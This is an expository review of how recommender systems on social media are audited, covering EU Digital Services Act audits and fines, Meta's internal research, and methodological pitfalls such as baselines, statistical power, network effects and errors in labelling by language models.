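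Whether the results were conclusive depends largely on the number of participants. A simple comparison would need around 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, the size found in the Facebook experiment by Allcott's team. If Project Mercury had far fewer participants, Meta could be right that it was inconclusive, even though its findings point in the same direction as the published ones.

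The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm*. The Nielsen study would contradict that statement directly only if it had included enough teenage girls to analyse separately. The study still shows that Meta knew how to run an experiment that could have answered the question.

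At a trial in August 2026, lawyers for 29 US states accused Meta of covering up internal research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that it was "news to me" that employees had limited how much data on teenagers' safety reached him (Bell, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, 2026). Raji and colleagues had stressed that internal auditors must identify the people with the power to act on their findings, and an audit can hardly influence a decision if staff keep it from the person who makes it.

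Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes other unsealed documents, in which Meta rejected its own staff's proposals to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

Court documents are also a biased sample, because the plaintiffs' lawyers pick the passages that help their case, just as a company can pick the studies that make it look good. A public register of every study a company starts, with its design and sample size, would let outsiders see which studies' results were never published.

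Another remedy is to let people outside the company help decide what its experiments measure. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) proposed that governments work with platforms to add measures of harm to the A/B tests that the platforms already run. The government would learn how the recommender affects users' attitudes towards violent extremist content, for example, while the code and personal data stayed with the company. The proposal relied on companies agreeing to take part, and by November 2021 the New Zealand government had invited one company.

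## Mandatory audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The DSA requires the largest platforms in the EU to undergo a yearly audit, whereas they can decline requests to measure the harm their recommenders do. The auditor judges whether the platform has met its legal duties, but does not have to find out whether it has harmed anyone.

### The yearly cycle at TikTok

The European Commission designated TikTok as a very large online platform on 25 April 2023, and the strictest duties applied to it four months later. The company now goes through five steps every year:

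1. Assessment. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires TikTok to identify and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, lists five factors it must consider: the recommender, content moderation, terms and conditions, the advertising system and data practices.
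2. Mitigation. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the recommender or checking users' ages. TikTok must also consider how the measures affect fundamental rights, because removing too much content is a risk too.
3. Audit. Under Article 37, TikTok hires an independent firm to judge whether it has complied. It chose KPMG, a large accounting firm, for its first audit.
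4. Response. Unless the audit is fully positive, TikTok has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.
5. Publication. Article 42 gives TikTok three months from receiving the audit to publish it, along with the risk assessment and the response. It may leave out confidential information.

This process is slow. TikTok's first risk assessment was due in August 2023, KPMG's report is dated 9 September 2024, and platforms published the first audits in the last quarter of that year. By then, TikTok had presumably changed its recommender many times.

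A platform must also assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. In April 2024, TikTok released TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, a faster result than any audit produced. In August, the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw the rewards legally binding.

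### What auditors can see and decide

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for auditors. Before an audit starts, the platform must explain how its algorithms interact and describe its internal controls, the checks it uses to make sure it complies. The auditor can then demand any data it needs, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. An auditor with this much access could probably fill most of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in X's published code.

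For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". To reach a conclusion, the auditor needs "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. If it can't reach that level, it must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall result as one that fails most of its duties.

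The auditor bases its criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. Suppose TikTok's benchmark for breaking up repetitive content were a limit of three sad videos in a row. A feed that kept repeating three sad videos followed by one cat video would meet it, although 75% of the videos were sad. An auditor who found TikTok compliant with this benchmark but thought the benchmark poor would be expected to conclude "positive with comments".

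The rules on testing are also weaker in their binding articles than in their preamble, which states that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, such as scraping and adversarial testing. The articles require auditors to test algorithms only when they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider tests necessary, although auditors must always test the internal controls.

Auditors must judge whether a platform's measures against risks are effective, partly by comparing how it dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. This comes close to measuring harm, but an auditor could establish that TikTok now shows fewer sad videos in a row without learning whether teenagers feel better. Because the law requires reasonable measures, not a harmless service, a platform can comply even if it still harms some users.

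### What auditors did in the first reports

*Beyond the Checkbox*, by Solarova and colleagues, examines the 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covers three duties: letting users change how the recommender works, not showing minors ads based on profiling, and not targeting ads by sensitive data such as health or religion. The accounting firm EY audited all the platforms except TikTok.

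| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the recommender | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on all the changes made to the recommender during the year |
| No profiled ads for minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors because of a Commission investigation, and left TikTok's methods of determining age unexamined |
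| No ads targeted by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts make others responsible for the data used in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocks ads containing forbidden keywords |

The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. Its methods work well for controls that stay the same until somebody changes them, such as a rule that two managers must approve each payment. But a recommender keeps learning from its users, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how it will behave months later.

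EY's comparison of YouTube's recommendations was the closest to a behavioural test, but EY did not report how much the recommendations changed. On Facebook and Instagram, it checked only that users could reach the options, and an option can be easy to find but have little effect. The two reports were almost identical, although the platforms have different users.

The checks on advertising would also miss much. An advertiser who can't select a religion may still reach mostly people of that religion through permitted categories. The paired-ad audits of Facebook found that delivery could be skewed by race or sex even when the targeting was neutral, which a keyword filter would not detect.

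Auditors who rely on what a platform tells them may repeat its mistakes. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. The study found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite similar gaps. This suggests that KPMG was more candid than the other auditors, not that TikTok complied less. TikTok's negative conclusions are also hard to interpret, because the Commission's rules reserve "negative" for cases where the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform broke the law, and KPMG used it where evidence was missing.

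Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also did not analyse how the auditors judged the risk assessments. Their study is good evidence that the public cannot check the auditors' conclusions, but weaker evidence that the auditors did little testing.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published their first overview of systemic risks, based on submissions from platforms and campaign groups. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, the two bodies described large-scale risks but considered the platforms' measures effective. That conclusion deserves some caution because it rests partly on the platforms' own accounts.

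Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the newest risk assessments and audits in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, though not all of these documents were public by 1 December. They note that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Child protection was the main subject. Most companies now compare their practices with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, and Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. The guidelines may help auditors, who can now judge how a platform protects minors by benchmarks other than the platform's own.

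Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. It argued that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Generative AI also appears throughout the new risk assessments. Google added the risk of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated content on TikTok, so the figure does not show how well TikTok detects such videos.

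### The charge of audit-washing

Critics call an audit "audit-washing" when it makes a company look responsible without examining it closely. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which creates an obvious financial conflict of interest. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result. It also bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has sold the platform related services in the previous year or has already audited it for ten years in a row. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts, but a firm that hopes to keep auditing a platform for years still has a reason to be lenient.

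Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives. Platforms already pay the Commission an annual supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a similar fee could pay for auditors chosen by a regulator.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 makes platforms assess how their algorithms could expose children to harmful content, but unlike the Digital Services Act, it doesn't require a yearly independent audit. The regulator, Ofcom, can appoint a "skilled person" to examine a company at the company's expense. Because Ofcom makes the appointment, the examiner has less reason to please the company, but only companies that Ofcom selects have to undergo an examination.

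Another common criticism is that auditors lack shared benchmarks, so two of them can measure the same duty differently and reach opposite conclusions about identical systems. One standard for every service would have drawbacks, since a limit that suits TikTok's feed would make little sense for an online shop. Solarova and colleagues also accept that rigid standards could not keep up with changing algorithms. But these drawbacks hardly explain why Instagram and TikTok need different tests of whether a user's choice changes the feed.

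The European Commission responds to such criticism by saying that audits are only one of several sources of evidence for regulators. When it explained the audit rules, it also said it expected published reports to bring a "step-change" in transparency and let the public compare platforms. Publication has helped by allowing detailed criticism of the auditors' methods, but readers can't compare platforms properly when their auditors measured different things.

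Auditors can also reasonably defend their use of document inspection, though confidentiality agreements may prevent them from explaining their reasons in detail. The DSA covers many duties besides those on algorithms, such as handling complaints and publishing reports on content moderation, and inspecting documents is a sensible way to check those.

FTI Consulting's verdicts on Pornhub also show that an auditor can give a negative verdict on the company paying it. But anyone can see that a site lacks age verification, whereas few people could tell if an auditor had overlooked a problem in a recommender. The verdicts did not make Pornhub change its practices, since a negative audit carries no penalty. A penalty requires a decision by the Commission, which opened proceedings against Pornhub in May 2025 and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

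### Adding automated tests of behaviour

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with automated accounts to the yearly audits. Because the accounts can run for weeks, the auditor could see whether a setting keeps working as the recommender learns.

One proposed audit tests compliance with the ban on profiled ads for minors. For 20 days, the auditor runs accounts aged 14 to 17 alongside accounts aged 18 to 25 with the same mix of interests, and counts the ads that match each account's interest. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer such ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

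That last step is a mistake, because a platform that profiled nobody would show both groups equally few matching ads and fail the test. A platform would also tend to fail if the test used very few accounts, because small samples rarely produce significant differences. The team's later audit of TikTok used a better measure, comparing each minor's ads with those shown to minors who had other interests.

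The proposal to let auditors run A/B tests on a platform, as well as automated accounts, is sound, and the law might already allow it. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) point out in *How the DSA can enable a public science* that the Commission's definition of a test includes experiments.

Researchers without inside access developed most methods for auditing algorithms, so Panigutti and colleagues want to identify which methods suit auditors who have that access. For example, an auditor could run automated accounts in the platform's own test environment, where bot detection would not stop them. But the platform could supply a test environment that behaves better than the real one, so the auditor should repeat some tests on the live service.

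Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would have to build separate software for each platform and that researchers have had trouble replicating earlier audits. Auditors also can't use automated accounts to check a company's security or management, so these accounts would only supplement the existing audits.

### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to access platforms' data so they can study systemic risks and the measures against them. Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* describes the aim as producing evidence about possible threats to society and democracy.

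To get data that isn't public, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and be able to keep the data secure. The researcher must also show that the project needs the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for TikTok, Meta and X, decides on the application. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

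The Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. They list examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests. Researchers could use this data to look for harms that a platform's own analysts had ignored. Applications, data transfers and analysis take time, so researchers have had little chance to finish studies using this data.

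Access to public data is older, doesn't require a regulator's approval, and is open to more people, including researchers at non-profit organisations. Platforms can still obstruct it. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May. X rejected some only because the applicant was based outside the EU, even though the project concerned risks within it.

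### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One of the three grounds was that X restricted researchers' access to data. X had rejected applications for access and limited its free interface to 1,500 posts a month. It had also banned scraping, which the Commission considered a necessary method for studying X's recommender.

The Commission also found the blue checkmark deceptive. Twitter had used it to mark accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but X sold it to anonymous subscribers while keeping the same design. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to learn what the checkmark now meant.

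The remaining ground was X's advertising repository, the public archive of ads that the DSA requires. Users had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period for each search, so they could not discover a campaign they didn't already know about. Every search took at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it found nothing, because the tool made the browser check for results 100 times at two-second intervals. A French study found that the repository contained only 58% of the ads that a sample of users had seen.

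None of these grounds required the Commission to show that X's feed had harmed anyone. Fabbri points out that outsiders could in principle have reproduced most of the evidence, since anyone can time a search. Proving that a feed is addictive will probably require a different kind of evidence.

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted an action plan from X in July 2026. It has also been investigating X's recommender since January 2026.

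### Decisions on risk assessments

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, its first fine for a poor risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Jahangir (2026) adds in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu had also failed to properly evaluate the risks from its recommendation systems. The Commission could likewise fine a social media company whose assessment describes its recommenders only in general terms, even if nobody has measured the harm.

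In October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to improve, which includes checks similar to those in a good audit. The company will examine whether its recommenders spread illegal goods and will use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its remedies work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

In July 2026, the Commission imposed the largest DSA fine so far, €550 million, on AliExpress, another marketplace, for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It has not yet fined any company for harm caused by a social media feed. Its findings against TikTok's feed are preliminary, as are its July 2026 findings on addictive design at Facebook and Instagram.

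On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued further preliminary findings against Meta, this time over its risk assessment and its measures against scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports millions of deceptive ads, which people in the EU saw billions of times.

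## Why audits miss harms or fail to prove them

The European Commission could describe Meta's scam ads by counting them, because any scam ad is unwanted. Most claims about recommenders are harder to establish because they compare what users see or think with what they would otherwise have seen or thought, and even a careful audit can get that comparison wrong.

### Choosing a baseline

Imagine that 30% of the posts in a platform's recommended feed are conservative. In a chronological feed of posts from accounts that users follow, the share is 25%, and among all posts on the platform it is 35%. An auditor could calculate amplification as either

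30% ÷ 25% = 1.2

or

30% ÷ 35% ≈ 0.86

A liberal could complain that the platform promotes conservatives and a conservative that it suppresses them, and both would be quoting correct figures.

Neither a count of all posts nor a chronological feed is a neutral baseline. A count of all posts gives a spammer who posts a thousand times a day as much weight as a thousand people who post once. A chronological feed also rewards frequent posting and has no defence against spam, as Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* points out. For YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless. On X, the recommended feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that the recommended and chronological feeds therefore differ in which posts are available as well as in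 how X ranks them.

The choice of baseline affects how people interpret results. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports that news made up 3.26% of the tweets in people's chronological Twitter feeds and 0.94% in their algorithmic ones, and that the news in the chronological feeds agreed more with readers' own politics. Someone who treats the chronological feed as the natural baseline would say that the algorithm hides news, while someone who thinks people follow too many like-minded accounts could say that it broadens their reading.

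A chronological feed also depends on what the recommender did in the past. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate this with a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). They created 100 accounts with similar interests and a recommender that unfairly favoured some of them. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that they were as prominent in the chronological feed as in the recommended one, so comparing the feeds showed no amplification. If the earlier recommendations had been unbiased, the same comparison would have shown that the strongest favouritism multiplied those accounts' exposure by about four. When Lum and Lazovich weakened the favouritism after round 50 without removing it, the recommender even seemed to reduce the favoured accounts' exposure.

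Real people do not follow accounts at random, but the experiment on X's feeds found signs of the same process. Twitter's holdout group partly avoided the problem because its members had not been shown the ranked feed since 2016, but Twitter still suggested accounts for them to follow.

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) recommend comparing several algorithms instead of looking for a neutral one, so that each comparison answers a specific question. Comparing a recommender with a chronological baseline shows what would change if users switched to a chronological feed, and comparing it with its previous version shows what the latest update did. For content that nobody should see, Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline and counting how many people saw it.

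### Statistical power

An experiment also needs enough people to detect the difference it is looking for. With two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the standardized effect, and 1.96 standard errors is the usual threshold for significance. Adding 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.02, the largest in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, requires about 39,200 per group, because an effect one-fifth the size requires 25 times as many people. If outside researchers paid each participant $2.50, as in the experiment on X's feeds, they would spend $196,000 on two groups of that size, before survey company fees.

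Platforms can run much larger experiments than outside auditors can, for almost nothing. With a million users per group, a company can reliably detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations, while a team with 500 people per group needs an effect of about 0.18. The Twitter holdout group that Huszár and colleagues used had more than a million users.

A null result from a small study may mean little. If the true effect is 0.02, a study with 1,570 people per group has only about a 9% chance of detecting it. Such a study can still provide evidence against larger effects. An estimate of 0.02 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which excludes an effect of 0.1. Auditors should report that interval, because "no significant effect" could describe either a precise estimate near zero or one so imprecise that it is nearly worthless.

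Significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true effect. In the same study, an estimate has to be at least 0.07 to count as significant, so every significant result in the right direction would be at least 3.5 times the true effect. About 7% of significant results would point in the wrong direction.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) finds that statistically significant results overstate the true effect by only 12% on average when statistical power is 80%, but that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. In one example, a survey found that the most attractive parents had 56% daughters and other parents 48%. Known influences rarely change the sex ratio by more than one or two percentage points. If the true difference were one point, significant results from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average. Gelman and Carlin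 advise researchers to calculate the likely exaggeration using a plausible effect size from other evidence, not the estimate they have just obtained.

Outsiders may not be able to make up for small experiments by analysing millions of users who chose their own settings. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) tested this approach on four Twitter features, including the ranked feed and two kinds of notification. Twitter had run an A/B test of each feature, in which between 1% and 10% of the treatment group opted out. The researchers compared users who opted out with those who didn't, and checked the result against the A/B test. The comparison gave poor estimates for all four features, even after adjusting for known differences between users, and got the direction of the effect wrong for three of them.

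### Effects on a whole society

Even a very large experiment can miss an effect that reaches both the treatment and control groups. If a ranking algorithm promotes insults, politicians may write more of them, and people in the control group will read them too. Suppose the algorithm makes its users 2 points more hostile through the posts it selects, and makes everybody 5 points more hostile by changing how politicians write. Hostility then rises by 7 points in the treatment group and 5 points in the control group, so the measured effect is only 2 points.

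There is some evidence that public figures and publishers adapt their posts to what does well on a platform. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study that measured a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians and attributed it partly to the positive feedback their uncivil tweets received. Stray and colleagues report that when Facebook made sensational posts about health and politics less visible, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. Publishers would have had no reason to do so if Facebook had changed the feeds of only a few thousand people.

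Effects can also spread from users to their friends. In one Facebook experiment, a message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the message produced 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A simple comparison of individuals would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

Researchers can capture more of these effects by randomly assigning whole towns, online communities or clusters of friends. This costs a lot of statistical power because people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional resident provides less new information. The usual adjustment is

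effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of people per town and r is the correlation between people in the same town. With 100 towns, 1,000 people in each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 100,000 participants are worth about 9,100 independent ones. That is plenty to detect an effect of 0.1 but far too few for 0.02, which needs 78,400. Recruiting more people in the same towns would hardly help, since the effective sample could never exceed 10,000. The researchers would need about 860 towns of this size.

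Clusters of friends are also hard to isolate. In *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks*, Nandy, Basu and colleagues (2019), who worked at LinkedIn, explain that almost every cluster in a dense network like LinkedIn has many links to others. A company can ignore those links and accept a biased result, or use only the few isolated clusters and lose statistical power. The paper's alternative assigns individuals rather than clusters to each version, and adjusts the feeds of additional users so that each participant's posts get roughly the exposure they would get if everybody had the new version. The method assumes that people who post care only about their total exposure, and only the platform can carry it out.

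None of these designs would show how national politicians and broadcasters respond, because politicians and broadcasters write for every town at once. A platform could try out a new recommender in one country at a time, as Stray and colleagues suggest. But researchers comparing two countries can't easily distinguish the effect of a feed from that of an election or a recession in one of them.

### Errors in labelling content

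Audits that measure what a feed contains depend on people or programs classifying its content correctly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which do not consistently favour one label, from systematic errors, which do. Systematic errors can create or hide a skew even when nearly every label is right.

An audit can report a skew that does not exist, or miss a real one, if the language model labelling its videos recognises attacks on one party more reliably than attacks on the other. Suppose 10% of the videos shown to Democratic accounts attack Democrats, and 10% of those shown to Republican accounts attack Republicans. The model recognises 95% of the attacks on Democrats but only 70% of the attacks on Republicans, perhaps because the latter use more irony, and makes no other mistakes. The audit would report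 9.5% for Democratic accounts and 7% for Republican accounts, although about 98% of the labels are correct. If the true figures were 10% and 13.6%, the audit would report 9.5% for both.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0 to measure how far labeling errors can distort a result. Labels with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels with about 94% accuracy, but with most of their errors in one group of patients, gave 0.37 and 1.43. They also used different language models to relabel news reports from an earlier study of Russian state television. Labels from some models reproduced the original finding that the reports tended to credit officials with good economic news, while labels from others suggested that the reports blamed officials for bad news.

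People make systematic errors too. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an Austrian experiment in which human coders were more likely to rate a statement as positive if it carried the Greens' name and as negative if it carried the far-right FPÖ's name. Hiding the party's name is an easy remedy, but it works only when the rest of the text doesn't reveal the party.

Changing the model partway through a project is risky because different models err in different directions. For example, a lenient model makes a platform look safer than it is, while one that overuses neutral labels makes public opinion look less polarized (*Two Wrongs, No Right*, 2026).

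In the TikTok election audit, Ibrahim and colleagues dropped the roughly 11% of videos for which no two of their three language models gave the same political stance. Voting removes many of the errors that models make independently but not those they share, and two of the three models came from OpenAI, so they may share some. Still, missed attacks alone are unlikely to explain the main result. If the Democratic and Republican groups had received attacks on their own side equally often, the models' detection rate would have had to be about 2.4 times as high for attacks on Democrats as for attacks on Republicans.

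A broader test suggests that auditors should routinely check for such errors. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to relabel data from 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the new labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses and small models for about half, usually by missing a real effect. Classifying political ideology was among the riskiest tasks. Today's models are presumably more accurate, but their remaining errors can still bias results if most are in the same direction.

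Human labels are the best protection, but they are expensive. Baumann and colleagues found that false positives stayed around 10% when researchers used only 100 human labels, but rose to between 30% and 40% when they added a language model's labels without correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but made researchers miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. In an audit of political content, people could label a random sample from each group of accounts to measure how often the model misses an attack. Auditors could then divide the reported 7% by the 70% detection rate to recover the true 10%, although a small sample would make the detection rate uncertain.

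### Results that go out of date

An audit describes a recommender as it was when the auditors collected their data. The experiment on X's feeds used data from the summer of 2023, but its results appeared in 2026, after X had rewritten its recommender.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* shows how much an audit's results can change in a few years. In early 2025, its researchers spent about nine person-months repeating an audit from more than three years earlier. The feeds of accounts that behaved identically were 35% similar on average in the original audit, but only 10% similar in the repeat. The strongest signal of a user's interests had also changed, from following a creator to watching a video.

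TikTok's recommender had probably changed, but the researchers' method may explain part of the difference. When they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok did not register those made on its website. The results also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Accounts in different countries had almost nothing in common under a strict comparison of hashtags, but their feeds were about 65% similar under a looser one.

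A platform might also treat accounts that it recognises as an auditor's differently from those of ordinary users.

The best remedy for outdated results is to repeat the same test regularly and publish the code and data, so that others can tell whether the recommender, the available videos or the method has changed. Testing too early can also mislead. Stray and colleagues report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, so a measurement from the first two weeks may not show the eventual effect.

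### The dispute over causal evidence

Researchers disagree about how far experiments can settle whether social media harms society. Some give randomised experiments more weight than any other evidence, and have argued that the Meta experiments "rule out" moderate or large effects on outcomes such as polarization. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disagree, arguing that experiments on individuals usually underestimate effects on society because participants influence each other and because years of earlier use may have lasting effects. Similarly, if long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would remain nearly as fluent, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

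One proposal is to combine experiments, observational studies and theoretical models, which depend on different assumptions. An example is the research on X's community notes, which are fact-checks written by users. Experiments suggested that the notes worked well, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that they would hardly reduce exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts' posts spread widely before a note appears. Observational studies then confirmed that the notes came too late, so the experiments had overstated their benefit.

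The proposal is sensible, but it could make the claim that social media polarizes people impossible to refute if critics attribute every null result to underestimation. Observational studies can also agree and still be wrong if they share a flaw, such as comparing people who chose different settings. The Meta results are reasonable evidence against large, quick effects on individuals, but much weaker evidence about slow effects on a whole society. People who believe in the slow effects could make their view testable by predicting, for example, that a new feed will change opinions more when an entire town receives it than when scattered individuals do.

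Bak-Coleman and colleagues also ask whether governments need causal proof before they intervene. They think legal or moral reasons may sometimes be enough, for instance when a platform fails to stop the spread of illegal content. Waiting for proof lets any real harm continue, while acting without it risks imposing a remedy that is useless or restricts speech. How to weigh these risks is partly a question of values.

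### From an effect to a harm

An auditor who calls a measured effect a harm is also making a value judgment. In a Facebook survey that a former employee disclosed, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The company replied that the headline on this finding could have noted positive or neutral effects instead. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) concede in *8%–10% of Algorithmic Recommendations Are ‘Bad’, but…* that the company had a point, since 37% of teenagers said Instagram made them feel better. A larger survey could not settle whether a benefit to many teenagers can make up for distress to others, because that is a moral question.

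Hilbert and colleagues combined 151 audits and calculated that 8% to 10% of recommendations were "bad", a category that includes misinformation, job discrimination and extremist videos. They compare this with the roughly 7% of food samples in which US regulators tolerate defects such as mould. They call their classification subjective and say they chose the crude word "bad" to avoid a false sense of precision. They counted risky recommendations rather than people who came to harm. The average is also a poor guide to an ordinary user's feed, because many auditors give their accounts a history of watching harmful material.

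Political effects are even harder to classify. A conservative may welcome a feed that moves people's views to the right, and a liberal may consider it a harm. Both might still object to a company having that much influence over voters in either direction.

Auditors can make this judgement easier to examine by stating, before measuring anything, what change would count as a harm, how large it must be and why. They can also ask the people affected, such as teenagers and their parents, and publish the results in enough detail for readers with other values to draw their own conclusions. Legislators have already made much of this judgement for job ads by banning sex discrimination, so an auditor has to show only that the ads reached men and women unequally without a good reason. There is no comparable legal limit on how much sadder a feed may make teenagers if it also keeps them in touch with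 their friends.
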